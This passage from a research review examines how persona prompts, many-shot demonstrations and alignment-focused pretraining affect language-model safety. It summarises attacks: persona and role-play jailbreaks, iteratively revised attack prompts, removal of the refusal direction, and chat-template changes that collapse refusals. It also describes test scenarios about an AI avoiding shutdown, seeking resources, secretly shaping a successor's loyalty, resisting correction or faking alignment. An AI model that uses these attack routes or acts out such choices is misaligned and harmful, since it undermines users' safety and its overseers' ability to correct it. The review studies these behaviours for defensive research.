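With the neutral description, the rates were 3.3 per cent on Llama and 10.7 per cent on Gemma. The worst personas were a careless, disorganised person on Llama (41.4 per cent) and a psychopath on Gemma (53.3 per cent). A kind, cooperative persona did slightly better than the neutral description on both models. The four models without reasoning ranked the personas in broadly the same order, as one would expect if they had learned similar characters from similar text.

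The neutral description called the model a helpful AI assistant, while the sample trait descriptions called it a person. The increase could come partly from removing the assistant's identity rather than from the traits. Removing that identity cannot fully explain the results, because the kind person was safer than the neutral assistant. But the traits do not always predict the result either. On Gemma, an organised, kind and unusually calm persona gave unsafe replies 47.8 per cent of the time, compared with 12.3 per cent for a similar persona with average calmness.

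Averaged over both kinds of prompt, the reasoning models DeepSeek and QwQ gave unsafe replies 17.9 and 15.2 per cent of the time, respectively. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning gives partial protection. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because with the description alone both models' rates were within the range of the models without reasoning, and neither model was compared with itself before reasoning training.

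The effect of the harmless examples is surprising if every in-character reply strengthens the persona. Perhaps the examples showed that a careless person could still be harmless. In a control test on Llama, harmless examples without a persona only reduced unsafe replies from 3.3 to 2.8 per cent. Kim and colleagues had found that harmless demonstrations could make Llama models more compliant, but their prompts were usually much longer and told the model to act without restrictions.

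Describing a trait in the prompt can also have a very different effect from adding the corresponding vector to the model's internal activity. When Li and colleagues gave Llama an organised and kind persona with average calmness, it gave unsafe replies 3.7 per cent of the time if they described the persona in the prompt and 81.8 per cent if they added vectors. The two methods also produced quite different internal activity. Steering a model along a trait therefore does not reliably show what a persona prompt would do.

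Persona prompts can also make a model safer. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), a "safety monitor" persona raised the share of attacks one model refused on one benchmark from 53.2 to 70.9 per cent.

### One description compared with many examples

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) compared the two kinds of prompt on Llama 3.3 70B. They used 15 personas, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and unnamed types such as a Victorian spiritualist. One prompt described the persona in detail. The other contained questions and answers with facts about the persona's life but never gave the name. They then asked the model about its name, birthplace and so on, and counted the replies that were in character. They also rated its answers to open questions from 0 (a generic assistant) to 100 (deeply in character).

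| Prompt | Identity replies in character (%) | Rating on open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 100 | 59 |
| 2 facts | 0 | 3 |
| 6 facts | 10 | 5 |
| 10 facts | 25 | 13 |
| 20 facts | 47 | 28 |
| 32 facts | 50 | 30 |

In Bayesian terms, one description supplied more evidence than 32 facts. The comparison favours the description because it states who the character is, while the model has to infer this from the facts. The averages also cover a wide range of results. With enough facts, the model adopted some famous people's identities 80 to 100 per cent of the time, but it never adopted those of some obscure people. The facts presumably work only if the model learned enough about the person in training to recognise who they describe.

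A few harmless facts can change behaviour well beyond their subject. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B innocuous facts about Adolf Hitler's life, which a filter for harmful demonstrations would not have caught. After about six facts, the model identified as Hitler half the time, and its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to about 53. The change followed the S-shaped curve that Bigelow and colleagues' formula predicts.

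Afonin and colleagues' narrow demonstrations of bad behaviour had a similar effect, but with 64 to 256 examples instead of about six. The studies used different models and measures, so the numbers are only loosely comparable. A difference in this direction still makes sense, because several facts about one man's life soon rule out everyone else, whereas bad advice on one subject could come from someone malicious, ignorant or joking.

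A persona description changes a model's behaviour immediately, but the effect can fade. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters in conversations of more than 100 rounds. At first, the models complied with more harmful requests than they did without a persona, and also refused more harmless ones. As the conversations continued, they refused more of the harmful requests, and their behaviour approached that of the same models without a persona. The conversations fitted easily within the context windows, so the models still had the description.

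If every reply in character counted as another demonstration, the persona should have become stronger. One possible reason it did not is that users' requests can draw the model back towards the assistant. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that characters faded more when users asked for practical help than when they asked the characters about themselves. Lu and colleagues had Qwen play a character involved in financial crime, then asked it ordinary practical questions. Its activity returned to the assistant's usual range, and it refused the next harmful request about half the time.

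### Playing a villain and acting on a villain's values

A novelist can write a murderer's threats without wanting to hurt anyone. A model might likewise speak a villain's lines in a story without acting on the villain's values when it advises a user or carries out a task. Most measures in these studies do not distinguish playing a character from adopting its values. Li and colleagues' classifier detects unsafe replies, and Lu and colleagues' judge detects harmful ones, regardless of what produced them. The distinction doesn't matter to someone who wants dangerous instructions, because the instructions work equally well if the model was only acting.

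*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested how faithfully models play characters ranging from moral paragons to pure villains. The performances became less faithful as the characters became less moral, and highly safety-aligned models played villains particularly badly. Safety training therefore seems to restrict fiction as well as real assistance. But the quality of the acting doesn't show whether a model has adopted the villain's values or whether its own are secure.

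Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether a model treats a character's beliefs as true. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to tell true statements from false ones. They gave the models false claims that a persona would have believed, such as the old theory that an ether carries light waves. Under a persona prompt, the probe rated these claims somewhat higher than false claims the persona would have rejected, but still did not rate them as true.

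The researchers also presented such claims as the model's own replies and asked whether it was sure. A version of Llama fine-tuned on a character's replies defended them only 14.2 per cent of the time, and versions given only a prompt did so even less often. The models often withdrew the claim while staying in character. By contrast, a version with emergent misalignment, produced by training on bad medical advice, defended false claims 56 per cent of the time and used them in later reasoning 82 per cent of the time. Its probe scores for false claims about historical atrocities had also moved noticeably towards those of true statements.

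This suggests that a persona prompt mostly changes what a model says, while some kinds of fine-tuning also change what it treats as true. But the probe may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds. Belief in the ether is also a factual belief rather than a value, and a model could keep all its factual beliefs and still help with a crime. A better test of values would give the model a character, assign it an unrelated task and check whether it pursued the character's goals without being asked. The studies by Berczi and colleagues and by Afonin and colleagues come closer to this by asking unrelated questions, but they mainly test what a model says rather than what it does.

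## How do models aligned in pretraining behave when the prompt works against them?

If persona prompts work by calling up characters that a model learned in pretraining, changing those characters might change what the prompts can do. Two teams have trained small models from scratch to see how pretraining data affects an assistant's behaviour. Both found effects that lasted through post-training, but only one tested its models with prompts designed to make them misbehave.

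### Models that differ only in what they read about AI

Tice and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The models differed only in their training data about AI. One received ordinary data. For another, a keyword filter removed most text about AI systems, about 9 per cent of the pretraining data. Two more received the ordinary data plus invented news articles, research papers, stories and other texts about an AI facing a high-stakes choice. These documents made up about 1 per cent of the two models' training tokens. The AI chose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

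The test had 4,174 questions, each offering an aligned action and a misaligned one. The misaligned action would help an AI pursue almost any goal, for instance by avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' values or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own. The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions. The other 1,503, based on a textbook about AI safety, tested whether the effect carried over to new situations.

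Before post-training, the model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action on 45 per cent of the first group of questions and 40 per cent of the textbook questions. Good examples reduced these rates to 9 and 6 per cent, and filtering to 31 and 22 per cent. Bad examples raised the first rate to 51 per cent but left the second unchanged. The drop on the textbook questions shows that the model trained with good examples had learned more than the answers to particular questions, although the textbook questions had the same format as the first group and similar themes.

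Tice and colleagues suggest that filtering helped less because the filtered model's training data contained almost nothing about AI systems in such situations. The good documents often described an AI that considered the misaligned action and then rejected it.

### Four friendly system prompts

The researchers then post-trained every model in the same way, on about 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs, and repeated the test with four system prompts. One contained only instructions on how to answer. The other three also described the model as an AI assistant, a helpful AI assistant, or a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant. The table shows the percentage of misaligned choices on the first group of questions.

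| Training data about AI | Before post-training | Plain prompt | AI assistant | Helpful | Helpful, honest, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7 | 34.9 | 41.0 | 40.3 | 33.5 |
| Filtered out | 30.9 | 30.8 | 31.4 | 32.5 | 27.7 |
| Good examples throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 | 12.4 | 14.1 | 9.3 |
| Good examples in midtraining only | 6.0 | 24.2 | 20.2 | 22.2 | 13.8 |
| Bad examples throughout | 50.8 | 26.9 | 26.8 | 24.6 | 20.9 |
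| Bad examples in midtraining only | 67.2 | 44.6 | 46.8 | 46.3 | 42.3 |

Across the four prompts, the ordinary model made misaligned choices 34 to 41 per cent of the time, compared with 9 to 14 per cent for the model given good examples throughout training. The difference between the models persisted when ordinary instructions changed. But none of the prompts was hostile, so the results don't show how the aligned model would behave if someone told it to be ruthless.

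Telling the ordinary model that it was an AI assistant raised its rate of bad choices from 34.9 to 41.0 per cent. The same words hardly affected the filtered model or the one trained with good examples throughout. One would expect this if the label makes a model draw on what it has read about AI. Ordinary web text describes many dangerous AI systems, the filtered text describes few, and the invented documents describe better ones.

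The aligned model's rates varied by about 5 points across prompts, compared with 7.5 for the ordinary model, but rates near zero tend to vary less in percentage points. On the log-odds scale from the Bayesian account, the gap between the best and worst prompts was 0.47 for the aligned model and 0.32 for the ordinary one, so if anything, prompts shifted the aligned model slightly more, though from a much better starting point. Four friendly prompts are too few to measure this well, but there is no sign here that good examples made the model less responsive to instructions.

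Two models from other developers show how much the rest of training matters. Across the same four prompts, the rate for Meta's Llama 2 7B ranged from 18.8 to 44.1 per cent. The rate for Olmo 3 7B, which was trained without any of the invented documents, stayed between 13.3 and 15.2 per cent. Low and stable rates evidently don't require this kind of pretraining, although Olmo 3 7B also had about ten times as much training data.

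Only one model in the study, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, received a prompt that asked for misaligned answers. To check that the questions had clear answers, Tice and colleagues asked it to indicate what a misaligned AI would choose. It picked the misaligned action 99 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent when the prompt described it as helpful, harmless and honest. Because the prompt asked for a prediction, this result doesn't show that the model adopted a misaligned AI's values. It does show that a model with a near-perfect score can still give misaligned answers almost every time when asked. The 6.9-billion-parameter models are public, so other researchers could test hostile prompts on them.

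### A separately named character

An alignment prior belongs to a persona by definition, so a model could have good tendencies as "an AI" and different ones under another name. This would matter for any prompt that renames the assistant.

Tice and colleagues tested part of this idea by inventing a character whose name was a new token that appeared nowhere else. They added 28,872 stories to midtraining in which this character behaved well in various times and places. When a prompt told the model that it was this character, it made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model. The stories were much less effective than the invented documents about AI, perhaps because much of their text was plot and scenery and they rarely involved the kind of choice in the test.

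The researchers regard this as some evidence that developers can build an alignment prior for characters other than the AI assistant. The evidence is weak because the model trained on the stories was also trained on filtered data. Filtering alone had reduced misaligned choices from 45 to 31 per cent, so it could account for some or all of the improvement.

The good examples also had little effect on general personality. On a test with about 8,000 multiple-choice questions, they lowered scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy before post-training but hardly changed the five standard personality traits. Post-training removed most of the differences between models, and psychopathy scores still varied with the system prompt. The documents seem to have taught the models how an AI acts in a crisis rather than given them a general personality. These models might therefore be no more resistant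 than ordinary ones to a prompt that asks for a callous or manipulative character.

The good examples also did not protect against emergent misalignment. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, all of the models became broadly misaligned.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the same documents on a more capable model, about the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the good documents, another on 230,000 of the bad ones and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics, code and similar problems, without any safety training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the models still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations and tasks, the copies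 trained on good and bad documents usually behaved about equally well.

This doesn't contradict the original result, because OpenAI used only about 340 million tokens of the documents and added them late. But it suggests that a disposition can appear strong on questions resembling the training documents and have little influence elsewhere. A hostile prompt would usually be very unlike those documents.

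### Putting the assistant's own voice into pretraining

Tice and colleagues' documents mostly describe an AI from the outside. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* tested adding text written in the assistant's voice. The researchers started with 500 billion tokens of ordinary text and selected about a tenth of the documents, some that a classifier had flagged as harmful and some harmless. For each one, another language model wrote a first-person "reflection" of about 50 tokens, which judged the text according to a written constitution with 35 articles on matters such as honesty, harm and personal autonomy. The same special marker introduced each reflection and, later, the assistant's replies in post-training.

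The main experiment compared five models with 3 billion parameters:

- The ordinary model had no reflections.
- The filtered model had no reflections and did not learn from documents flagged as harmful.
- The early model read reflections throughout pretraining.
- The late model learned from the same reflections, but only in midtraining.
- The combined model learned from them in both periods.

All five models then had the same post-training on 300,000 conversations, a tenth of them about safety. The replies in these conversations expressed the character from the reflections and cited the same constitution. The late model's midtraining took about 73,000 steps, compared with about 25,000 for the corresponding stage of the early model, because each document with a reflection filled a whole training sequence.

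The researchers first measured the models' values with 678 questions, each offering four actions, only one of which complied with the constitution. The early model chose that action 66.7 per cent of the time and the ordinary model 55.2 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. On the 217 hardest questions, the early model scored about 14 percentage points higher than the late one.

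They also tested the models on a collection of moral dilemmas built by other researchers, covering situations that the training data did not target. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must choose between reporting them and keeping the drug available. The early model chose risky actions, such as deception or power-seeking, about 18 points less often than the ordinary model and 19 points less often than the late model. Many of the collection's original labels were unreliable, so the team based its results on the 43 per cent it judged clearly correct.

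Among smaller models, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, the early model led the ordinary one by only about 2 points on the dilemmas and the late one by about 4. The researchers conclude that the advantage of early training grows with scale. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, especially since they trained each model only once and chance differences between training runs can be large.

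### Eight kinds of jailbreak test

The same paper measured how often the models complied with harmful requests on eight benchmarks. Some benchmarks used direct requests, while others used persuasive rewordings, role-play, attacks that had worked on another model, or a string of tokens optimised against the model itself. In the most successful test, an attacking model repeatedly revised its prompt in response to the target's replies. None of the benchmarks used the hundreds of demonstrations found in many-shot prompts. On most benchmarks, the researchers sampled five replies to each prompt and counted the attack as successful if any was harmful.

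All three models with reflections were more robust on average than the two without. Unlike in the tests of values, the late and combined models did better than the early one. Midtraining was enough to improve resistance to these attacks. The researchers suggest that recent exposure to reflections strengthens the refusals that post-training teaches.

The role-play benchmark is the one most like the persona prompts in the previous section. It combined 16 widely circulated role-play templates with 100 harmful requests, giving 1,600 prompts. These succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time on average across the five models, so no model's rate can have been above 5 per cent. Because the prompts rarely worked even on the ordinary model, this benchmark could not show whether early reflections help against role-play.

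These success rates are surprisingly low compared with those of Lu and colleagues' persona prompts, which led larger models to give harmful replies at least 65 per cent of the time. One possible reason is that the post-training data included examples of jailbreak attempts. The judge also counted a reply as harmful only if it gave practical help, so an attack would have counted as a failure if a small model tried to comply but wrote nonsense.

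The strongest attack, which kept revising its prompt, succeeded 45 per cent of the time on average. Reflections generally made the most difference against the stronger attacks, but this one was an exception.

Post-training had a larger effect on jailbreaks than reflections did. For comparison, the researchers trained the models on the same conversations with their original replies, which did not express the character from the reflections. The combined model's average attack success rate was 39 per cent with the original replies and 12 per cent with the rewritten ones. In the smaller models, rates across the five kinds of pretraining ranged from 35.1 to 43.7 per cent with the original replies and from 13.9 to 19.4 per cent with the rewritten ones. Rewriting the replies therefore lowered the rate by roughly 20 points or more, while changing the pretraining data never shifted it by more than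 9.

The researchers also varied the share of safety data in post-training from zero to 60 per cent. Attack success fell sharply once there was some safety data, but fell only modestly further when the share rose above 5 per cent. Scores on the constitution questions and the moral dilemmas hardly changed, and the early and combined models stayed ahead at every share. Pretraining seems to have largely determined scores on these two tests, while refusals depended more on post-training.

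#### Other models with safety data in pretraining

Maini and colleagues (2025) built SafeLM's pretraining data by filtering web text, rewriting unsafe documents as safer ones, adding examples of refusals and moral education, and marking harmful content with a special token. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, SafeLM had a lower attack success rate than the small models with reflections, but it also refused 33.2 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 13.6 to 17.2 per cent for the small models. SafeLM also had about ten times as much pretraining data.

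When the researchers applied their own post-training to SafeLM's base model, the share of harmless requests it refused fell to 17.3 per cent, but attacks succeeded more often. Some of SafeLM's robustness therefore came from a general tendency to refuse, which its original post-training had encouraged.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varied when safety measures began. With ordinary sampling, the safest base models came from starting after 20 or 60 per cent of pretraining. Starting in the middle also greatly improved resistance to attacks that add an optimised string of tokens to a request. With SafeBeam, a different way of generating replies, starting at the beginning gave the most robust model in one comparison. Starting earlier therefore does not always make a model more resistant to attacks, and the best time to start can depend on how the model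 generates text.

### Persona binding

In the persona selection model, post-training chooses among characters the model learned in pretraining. A good character in the pretraining data is therefore of little use if the assistant takes on a different one. Persona binding is post-training's success in tying the assistant to a character from pretraining.

Before post-training, the early model was barely distinguishable from the ordinary one. It answered 52.1 per cent of the constitution questions correctly, compared with 49.3 per cent for the ordinary model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the moral dilemmas, it was 2.8 points ahead. After post-training, these leads grew to 11.5 and 18.2 points. The prompts differed between the two stages, so only the gaps between the models can be compared across stages.

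Tice and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with the largest differences before post-training. The two teams may have found different patterns because they asked their questions differently. Tice and colleagues told their base models that they were an AI, which was the subject of the invented documents. The early model's base version received the questions as plain text, which may not have elicited the character that spoke after the special marker. If so, the base version had learned the values as part of that character, but the questions did not bring them out.

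To test what binding requires, the researchers changed the post-training replies and the marker separately. The early model's extra advantage on the moral dilemmas appeared only when the replies matched the character from pretraining. Using the same marker in both stages made little difference. Binding mattered less for the constitution questions and the jailbreak tests.

Another experiment showed that a value learned in pretraining can carry over to the finished assistant. The researchers chose five articles of the constitution and, for each one, removed every post-training example that cited it. They then gave the models prompts that would normally lead to a citation. The ordinary model never cited the missing article. The early model still cited it at 21 per cent of its usual rate on average, and cited four of the five articles at least occasionally. It can only have learned about them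 from the reflections.

In the same experiment, about four-fifths of the citations disappeared, which shows how much the assistant relied on post-training. Even when binding succeeds, the model keeps its other characters, because the reflections only add one well-behaved speaker to a corpus that still contains all the others. A persona prompt could still elicit any of them. A direct test would describe one of those characters in the prompt and repeat the moral dilemmas.

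### Changing the chat template

The researchers tested whether binding persists in an unfamiliar conversation format. After post-training, they changed the chat template (the arrangement of markers that identify the speakers) and repeated their tests without altering the weights.

Refusals collapsed in all five models, and the models with reflections lost the most robustness. Their choices on the constitution questions and moral dilemmas barely changed, and the early and combined models remained the most aligned. General abilities changed by at most 3 points, so the new format had not simply confused the models.

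The paper describes this test in two ways. According to the main text, the researchers replaced the special marker with the ordinary word "assistant". According to an appendix, they removed the whole template and began the prompt with five harmless factual questions and answers. The difference matters because the five examples show an assistant answering everything it is asked, which might by itself increase compliance, as harmless demonstrations sometimes did in Kim and colleagues' tests.

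In either version, the new format contained no instruction to behave badly. The refusals depended on details that a user or developer could change without harmful intent. Part of Claude 2.0's politeness also seemed to depend on such details in Anthropic's tests.

The researchers obtained a similar result by editing the models' weights. Earlier work had found that refusal depends largely on one direction in a model's internal activity, and that removing this direction stops most refusals. Removing it made all the models vulnerable, but the early and combined models kept most of their lead on values. The researchers conclude that values lie deeper than refusals and are harder to remove.

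### What multiple-choice probabilities can show about values

That conclusion depends on how the researchers measured values. The models never had to write what they would do. When asked for a letter, they picked whichever option came first about 95 per cent of the time, whatever it was. For the constitution questions, the researchers therefore presented each one four times, moving every option through positions A to D, and gave each option o the score:

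s(o) = ℓ₁(o) + ℓ₂(o) + ℓ₃(o) + ℓ₄(o)

Here ℓ₁(o) is the log probability the model gave to option o's letter in the first arrangement, and likewise for the other arrangements. The option with the highest total counts as the model's choice. Every option appears once in each position, so a constant preference for the first letter adds the same amount to every total and doesn't affect the choice.

The score can detect a preference that the position bias would otherwise hide. It shows which of four prepared actions the model rates most likely, but not whether the model would suggest that action without being given the options, or carry it out. The researchers used probabilities because small models often hedge or refuse in free-form answers about these situations.

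A high score can also reflect knowledge of what a good assistant should do. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a larger model that had neither trained on the constitution nor been shown it, chose the right action on 94.2 per cent of a sample of the questions. The early model had read millions of comments applying the constitution, so it may have been better only at recognising the approved answer. The moral dilemmas are stronger evidence because they came from a different source, but they also have the model choose between prepared actions. GPT-5.2's reversal on Tice and colleagues' questions shows how completely such choices can depend on what the prompt asks for.

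The measures of refusals and values also differ in sensitivity. If each reply to a harmful request has a 2 per cent chance of being harmful, the attack success rate, which is the chance of at least one harmful reply in five, is about 10 per cent. If a new template raises the chance for each reply to 20 per cent, the attack success rate rises to 67 per cent. On a multiple-choice question, the probability that a model gives to the good option could fall from 80 to 60 per cent without changing its score. Values might therefore seem more stable than refusals even if the template had weakened both.

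The two tests also put different pressure on the model. The jailbreak tests used harmful requests, while the questions about values had the model pick the best action or choose freely. A fairer comparison would use a prompt containing an argument for the bad option and measure how far the probabilities move. The researchers had already computed the probabilities, so they could report the size of each preference as well as the winning option.

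They also used each model's choices in the dilemmas to rank 16 values. The early and combined models put truthfulness and justice first, and their rankings agreed with the constitution on 65 to 75 per cent of the pairs of values it appeared to order. The other three models put learning and creativity first, and their rankings agreed on 28 to 32 per cent. With only 16 values, no single model's agreement differed significantly from chance.

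### Could pretraining fix a bad character just as firmly?

If pretraining can give a model a lasting good character, it could presumably give it a lasting bad one too. Developers might choose the wrong values, or write documents that teach something they did not intend. Tice and colleagues accept that people could use their method to instil bad values, but point out that people could use post-training the same way.

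Their results partly support the objection. After post-training, the model that had seen bad examples throughout pretraining made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model, 26.9 against 34.9 per cent with the plain prompt. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier to correct in post-training.

The effect of bad examples in midtraining lasted through post-training. With the plain prompt, they raised the rate of misaligned choices after post-training by about 10 points, while good examples lowered it by about 11. When the prompt called the model an AI assistant, the bad examples made a difference of only 6 points and the good ones 21. Whether a bad disposition survives post-training as well as a good one therefore depends on the prompt.

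Results from OpenAI's larger model give more reason to doubt that bad documents have a lasting effect. After reasoning training, the copy trained on bad documents scored at least as well in conversations as the copy trained on neither good nor bad documents, and on one test it scored better than the copy trained on good documents. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment failures may help a model learn better behaviour later. The same results are also evidence that good documents have little lasting effect.

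Another version of the objection is that a capable model might recognise the documents as invented, infer that its developers had tried to manipulate its picture of the world, and adopt the character of someone who distrusts those developers. Distrust learned in pretraining would then be hard to remove. Supporters of the method reply that no experiment has found this effect, and that a model with no prepared character seems at least as likely to resent its later training. Developers could also explain the documents' purpose in the training data.

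Tice and colleagues argue, but have not tested, that good pretraining might make hidden resistance less likely. Their reasoning is that a model that starts post-training with values close to the intended ones has less chance of picking up a wrong goal early on and then pretending to be aligned to protect it.

One result in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* suggests that a character that resists manipulation may also resist correction, which would make a mistake in its values harder to repair. The early model chose fewer risky actions overall, but the ordinary model did best in dilemmas about whether an AI should accept human changes to its behaviour or goals. This was one category out of seven, and a different training run might not reproduce the result.

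## Does alignment in pretraining flatten the many-shot curve?

No published study seems to have tested this directly, which would mean fitting many-shot curves to models that differ only in their pretraining data. Suitable models are public, including those from Tice and colleagues and from *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, but neither study tested them with long runs of bad examples. Arora and colleagues fitted curves to harmful behaviour but compared a base model with its instruction-tuned version, so their results concern post-training.

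### The nearest published results

The closest comparison is in an appendix to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of data filtering. It tested two instruction-tuned models with 1.7 billion parameters from Maini and colleagues' work on safer pretraining, one pretrained on ordinary data and the other on data without most toxic and harmful text. Each prompt contained a few harmful requests with compliant answers, followed by one of 250 new requests. GPT-4o judged whether the model tried to comply and how well it succeeded.

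In the one published comparison of this kind, models pretrained on filtered data were substantially more vulnerable on average to prompts containing demonstrations, and only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning. These averages include versions with extra defences added after pretraining. The attack used a single prompt length, so the result could reflect a lower intercept, a steeper slope or both. O'Brien and colleagues also warn against assuming that the result holds for large models.

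One possible explanation from earlier work is that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to resist it. A model that has read very little abuse might learn from post-training to refuse a few familiar kinds of request without learning what those requests have in common.

*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) gives a more favourable result for pretraining. It compared models pretrained on the same amount of misaligned data, either spread evenly or added in a growing share as training went on. After pretraining, both kinds of model produced misaligned text at similar rates. Both were then fine-tuned only on aligned text, and their error fell similarly. But in a targeted evaluation afterwards, the models trained on mostly aligned text early in pretraining assigned significantly lower probability to misaligned completions.

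Pretraining can therefore leave a difference that ordinary measures miss. The comparison did not vary the number of demonstrations, so it did not test whether this difference would also slow their effect.

### Adding documents about well-behaved AI

The simplest prediction is that Tice and colleagues' invented documents about well-behaved AI changed only the model's prior. These documents were a small part of the training data, and the rest still contained its stories about scheming machines. The model would still be able to predict how a misaligned AI behaves, and each demonstration in the prompt would shift its behavior as much as before.

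In that case, the documents give very little protection against a many-shot prompt. On the textbook questions with the plain prompt, the post-trained ordinary model chose the misaligned action 29.2 per cent of the time, and the model with good examples throughout training chose it 9.6 per cent of the time. If these rates are treated as probabilities, the gap in log-odds is about 1.4 nats. About seven demonstrations would close it if each shifted the log-odds by 0.2 nats, and about three would if each shifted them by 0.5. This estimate is rough because an average rate hides differences between questions, but it shows that a handful of demonstrations can cancel a large improvement in ordinary behaviour.

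The documents could even make the curve steeper. They often describe an AI that considers the misaligned action before rejecting it, and each question they covered had about 2,800 documents. A model trained on so many may recognise a misaligned choice more quickly, which would make each demonstration more informative. Wolf and colleagues suspected that post-training has a similar effect.

A failed experiment by O'Brien and colleagues makes this a little more plausible. They wrote biology documents full of deliberate errors and added them late in pretraining, hoping to make models more ignorant of a sensitive subject. The documents often raised the filtered models' scores on that subject instead. They suspect that the false documents still made the models familiar enough with biology to guess well on multiple-choice tests. If so, text written to counter something can also teach a model to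 recognise it.

The curve would flatten only if the model learned that a good AI can read a long series of bad choices and still choose well. The documents show an AI facing one difficult decision, so they do little to teach this.

### Reflections in the assistant's voice

The reflections in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* are more likely to change the slope. Half of the annotated text, by token count, was harmful, and in each harmful document the special marker and the reflection came after harmful text. Ackerman and Panickssery flattened Llama's curve by fine-tuning on a similar arrangement, in which harmful dialogues were followed by a polite reply.

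A model trained this way might learn that text before the marker gives no information about the character who speaks after it. In the Bayesian account, harmful demonstrations would then provide little or no evidence about that character, and the curve would be nearly flat. The early model was also trained on about 51 million annotated documents (not all harmful), while Llama was fine-tuned on only about 4,000 examples.

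This prediction may be wrong. The harmful documents were mostly web text, whereas a many-shot prompt shows an assistant complying repeatedly. The reflections commented on a document instead of answering a request. Anthropic's training on many-shot prompts was closer to the attack than either, yet it barely changed the slope.

The prediction also depends on where the marker appears. If a user pastes invented dialogues into one message, the marker comes only before the real reply, as it did in pretraining. If the harmful replies in the context carry the marker too, the context shows the model's own character misbehaving, which the reflections never did. The model might treat those replies as out of character or as evidence that the character has changed.

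Any protection would probably apply only to that one character. If a prompt asked the model to speak as someone else from the corpus, the many-shot curve would resemble the ordinary model's.

### Removing text or labelling it

Filtering is the only one of these methods that could remove the bad speaker from the model. In Arora and colleagues' account, a Bayesian learner's belief converges on whichever known source makes the demonstrations most likely. If pretraining never included the right source, the belief settles on the closest one available, and the curve levels off there. Suppose a rude speaker would give a certain reply 90 per cent of the time, but the rudest speaker left in the corpus after filtering gives it 30 per cent of the time. Filtering would then raise the lowest NLL the curve can reach from 0.1 to 1.2.

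*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025), a theoretical study of models that learn linear regression from examples in the prompt, points partly in the same direction. "Alignment" here means how closely the pretraining tasks match the test tasks, not good behaviour. A measure of the mismatch predicted how poorly the models performed, even for networks more complex than the one in the derivation. However, some mismatch could improve performance when data was limited, so removing a task from pretraining does not always make it harder to learn from a prompt.

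#### When the prompt supplies what is missing

The best evidence on filtering concerns factual knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove text about potentially dangerous biology. The stronger of their two filters removed 8 to 9 per cent of all documents. They tested the models with four-option questions on related but harmless material, excluding any that other models could answer from the options alone. The unfiltered model scored 43 per cent and the filtered models scored about 34 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

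The filtered models still scored lower than the unfiltered one when the prompt included sixteen worked questions and answers. They also withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text on the missing subject, over ten times as much as models protected only by post-training. These results are consistent with a high floor. Examples of correct answers to other questions contain little of the information needed to answer a new one.

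Filtering no longer protected the models when the prompt contained the information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions about the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles the internal activity that harmful material produces, stopped models from using the abstract. It also protected better than filtering against the 16-example prompts.

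Filtering resisted fine-tuning much better than circuit breaking did, but it resisted prompts less well. Resistance to one kind of attack is therefore poor evidence of resistance to the other, which matters because most arguments for early training rely on results about fine-tuning. None of the defenses O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood fine-tuning and an informative prompt together.

A model needs far less information to behave rudely or make bad choices than to do biology. A rude demonstration already contains most of what a model needs to be rude. O'Brien and colleagues make the same distinction, suggesting that filtering can durably remove precise knowledge but not a propensity, such as toxicity or a willingness to comply. Their result with the 1.7-billion-parameter models fits this, although they proposed the distinction partly to explain such results.

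Tice and colleagues' filtered model was trained on little text about AI, but its corpus still described plenty of people who lie, cling to power and put themselves first. If demonstrations show an AI behaving this way, those descriptions are close substitutes for the filtered text, so the model's floor would probably be low.

#### Labels

Developers can also keep harmful text and label it. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to build human preferences into pretraining, published a year before Anthropic described the power law. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* groups it with methods that remove, rewrite or tag harmful data. A model trained on tagged text learns both what harmful text looks like and which tag marks it. A run of harmful demonstrations could then prompt the model to produce harmful text, as the tag would. Tagging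 would therefore probably lower the model's prior on the bad speaker but leave the slope unchanged, because the model keeps all its knowledge of that speaker.

### A test with matched starting points

Tice and colleagues' public models would allow a much more direct test. Their printed sample question is about 130 words long with both options, or perhaps 180 tokens with formatting, so about 90 questions of that length would fit in the models' 16,384-token context windows. If the questions were shortened to 100 tokens, about 160 would fit. The demonstrations could be multiple-choice questions with the misaligned option selected, so the test would need no dangerous content.

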